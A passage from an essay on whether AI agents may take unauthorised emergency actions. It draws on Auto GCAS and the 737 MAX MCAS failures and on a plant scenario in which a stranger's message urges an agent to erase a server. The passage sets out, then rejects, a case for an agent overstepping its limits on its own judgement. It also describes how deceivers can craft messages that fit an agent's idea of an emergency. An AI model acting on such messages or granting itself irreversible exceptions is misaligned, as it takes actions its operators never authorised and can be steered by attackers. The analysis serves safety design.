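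A needless climb would usually do little harm, but it could be dangerous in close formation or ruin an attack. The designers therefore gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but it ranks last, so the system mustn't prevent a crash by doing something else dangerous.

Its record is good. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both counts come from the system's developers. Popular Science reports two cases in which the pilots fainted, regained consciousness during the climb and helped complete it.

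A count of saves doesn't measure how often the system intervenes unnecessarily or fails to intervene. The Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic climbs without a failure, which is some further evidence. If the tests were independent and realistic, that result rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could also move an aircraft's controls without waiting for the pilot. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, appeared too high. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic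 staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), identified several faults in its review of the aircraft:

- MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.
- If the false reading continued, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.
- Each command moved the stabiliser on the tail by a fixed amount, whatever its current position, so repeated commands could leave the pilots unable to hold the nose up with the elevator alone.
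- Safety depended on the crew recognising the problem and responding quickly.

A badly calibrated replacement sensor produced the false readings on the Lion Air flight (*Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, Los Angeles Times, 2019).

Comparing the two sensors would have taken almost no time, so *s* in the odds rule was close to 1, and acting on one sensor was almost never justified.

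Some invented numbers show how much the comparison can add. Suppose the angle is dangerously high on one flight in a million, and each sensor gives a false warning on one flight in 100,000. A warning from one sensor is then true only about 9% of the time. If the sensors fail independently and both give a warning, the warning is true more than 99.9% of the time.

MCAS also shows how small steps can add up to a drastic one. The pilots could have corrected one nose-down command, but each new command made the aircraft harder to control. An AI agent that judges every step separately could make the same mistake, for example by blocking one account after another because of the same false report. It should add up the damage from all its steps and require new evidence before repeating one.

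The pilots on board couldn't do much to guard against a system they didn't know about. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* states that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots about MCAS or how to override it, and that neither aircraft had an indicator to warn of a possible sensor failure.

Boeing's redesign addressed these problems. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS switches itself off if the sensors disagree. Switching off is a reasonable default because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A system whose failure to act would be deadly might need a third sensor to settle the disagreement.

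### Authority granted in advance

Before any emergency began, Auto GCAS and MCAS both had permission to act. MCAS shows that advance permission isn't enough to make an exception safe. But planning ahead gives people time to choose the trigger, limit the action, test how often it goes wrong and tell everyone who might need to intervene. The claimant can't change those decisions during the emergency.

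An agent that grants itself an exception has to decide, alone and in a hurry, what counts as an emergency, how high the stakes are and whether its evidence is good enough. If a deceptive message has distorted its judgement, that distortion also affects its decision to make an exception.

#### The case for letting an agent decide

Nobody can foresee every emergency, and few people would praise a night watchman who let a building burn because his instructions didn't mention fires. Suppose several of the plant's instruments all indicate that an intruder is about to open the valve, so *p* is 95%. Nobody answers the telephone, no hold would work and every check would finish too late. Erasing the server is then worth 93, and an agent that refuses because nobody gave it permission loses all 93.

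This is a strong argument if the agent really is in that situation, but an agent can mistakenly believe that it is.

#### Rare emergencies and common mistakes

Suppose ten in every million situations an agent meets are genuine exceptions, and it recognises all ten. Acting on them gains 10 × 100 = 1,000 units. The table shows what remains after subtracting the damage the agent does when it mistakes ordinary situations for exceptions.

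| How often it mistakes an ordinary situation for an exception | Mistakes per million | Total if each mistake loses 40 | Total if each mistake loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | −39,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | −3,000 | 900 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 25 | 0 | 975 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 600 | 990 |

Even an agent that is wrong only once in 1,000 situations would do great harm if it could erase servers on its own judgement. The same agent breaks even if the step it takes loses only 1 unit.

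An operator could let an agent make high-stakes exceptions if its error rate were low enough, but such a low rate is hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 40,000, the operator would need about 120,000 realistic tests without a mistake. Copies of the agent may also make the same mistakes.

Deceivers make the problem worse, because someone who knows what the agent regards as an exception can write a message that fits, claiming that the sensors are frozen, the supervisor is absent and two minutes are left. Even in the last row of the table, 15 successful deceptions would cancel the gain of 600. An attacker can also try to trigger an exception that people have authorised in advance, for instance by feeding a jet a false position, but he can get only the step they authorised, which in that case is a short climb.

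#### Authorising actions instead of emergencies

The operator can grant useful authority without foreseeing every emergency, by authorising types of action. For example, the agent might have permission to alert anyone on the staff at any time, and to disconnect any computer for ten minutes up to twice a day. The limits on disconnection would prevent a repeated false alarm from doing steadily more damage.

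This still leaves the case in which nobody foresaw the danger, nobody can be reached and only an expensive, irreversible step would help. An agent that is never allowed to take such a step alone will sometimes let a preventable disaster happen. The operator has to weigh that loss against the damage from exceptions the agent makes by mistake or because someone manipulated it. Given current evidence about agents' reliability, the damage from such exceptions seems likely to be larger.

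### The message at the plant

The warning in the original example meets none of the conditions:

| Condition | What the agent knows |
|---|---|
| Strong independent evidence | It has only a message from an unknown sender, and *p* is 5%. |
| Most of the benefit lost before a check | Only the sender says so. By the agent's own estimate, 85% would survive. |
| No adequate hold | It can disconnect the server for 1 unit. |
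| Nobody reachable | It hasn't tried to call the shift supervisor. |
| A step that would probably work | Nothing shows that erasing this server would keep the valve shut. |
| A small loss if the claim is false | A needless erasure loses 40 units, and nobody can fully undo it. |

No single change except much stronger evidence would justify erasing the server. A real deadline alone would still leave the threshold at 29%, and a good backup that reduced the loss from a needless erasure to 5 would alone leave it at 25%. Both changes together would lower it to just under 5%, so the erasure would be barely worthwhile. The agent would have to confirm both facts from the plant's own records, since a sender could easily invent them.

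Stronger evidence would help more. Confirmations from the sensors and an independent witness would raise *p* to about 94%, just above the 93% needed to justify erasing the server when the agent can disconnect it. But if erasing it had only an even chance of working, the threshold would be about 95%, and the agent should still hold and check.

The agent should therefore call the supervisor and read the sensors immediately. If the sensors support the claim, it should disconnect the server while she investigates.

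An operator worried about this kind of attack could build a better exception in advance by fitting a cut-off that closes the valve when two separate sensors show it opening without authorisation. The cut-off could warn the supervisor first if there was time, and she could reopen the valve after a false alarm. The engineers would need to make sure that the valve could close suddenly without danger and that an intruder on the control server couldn't disable the cut-off. The plant could then respond to a real attack within seconds, without the agent having to believe a stranger or erase anything.
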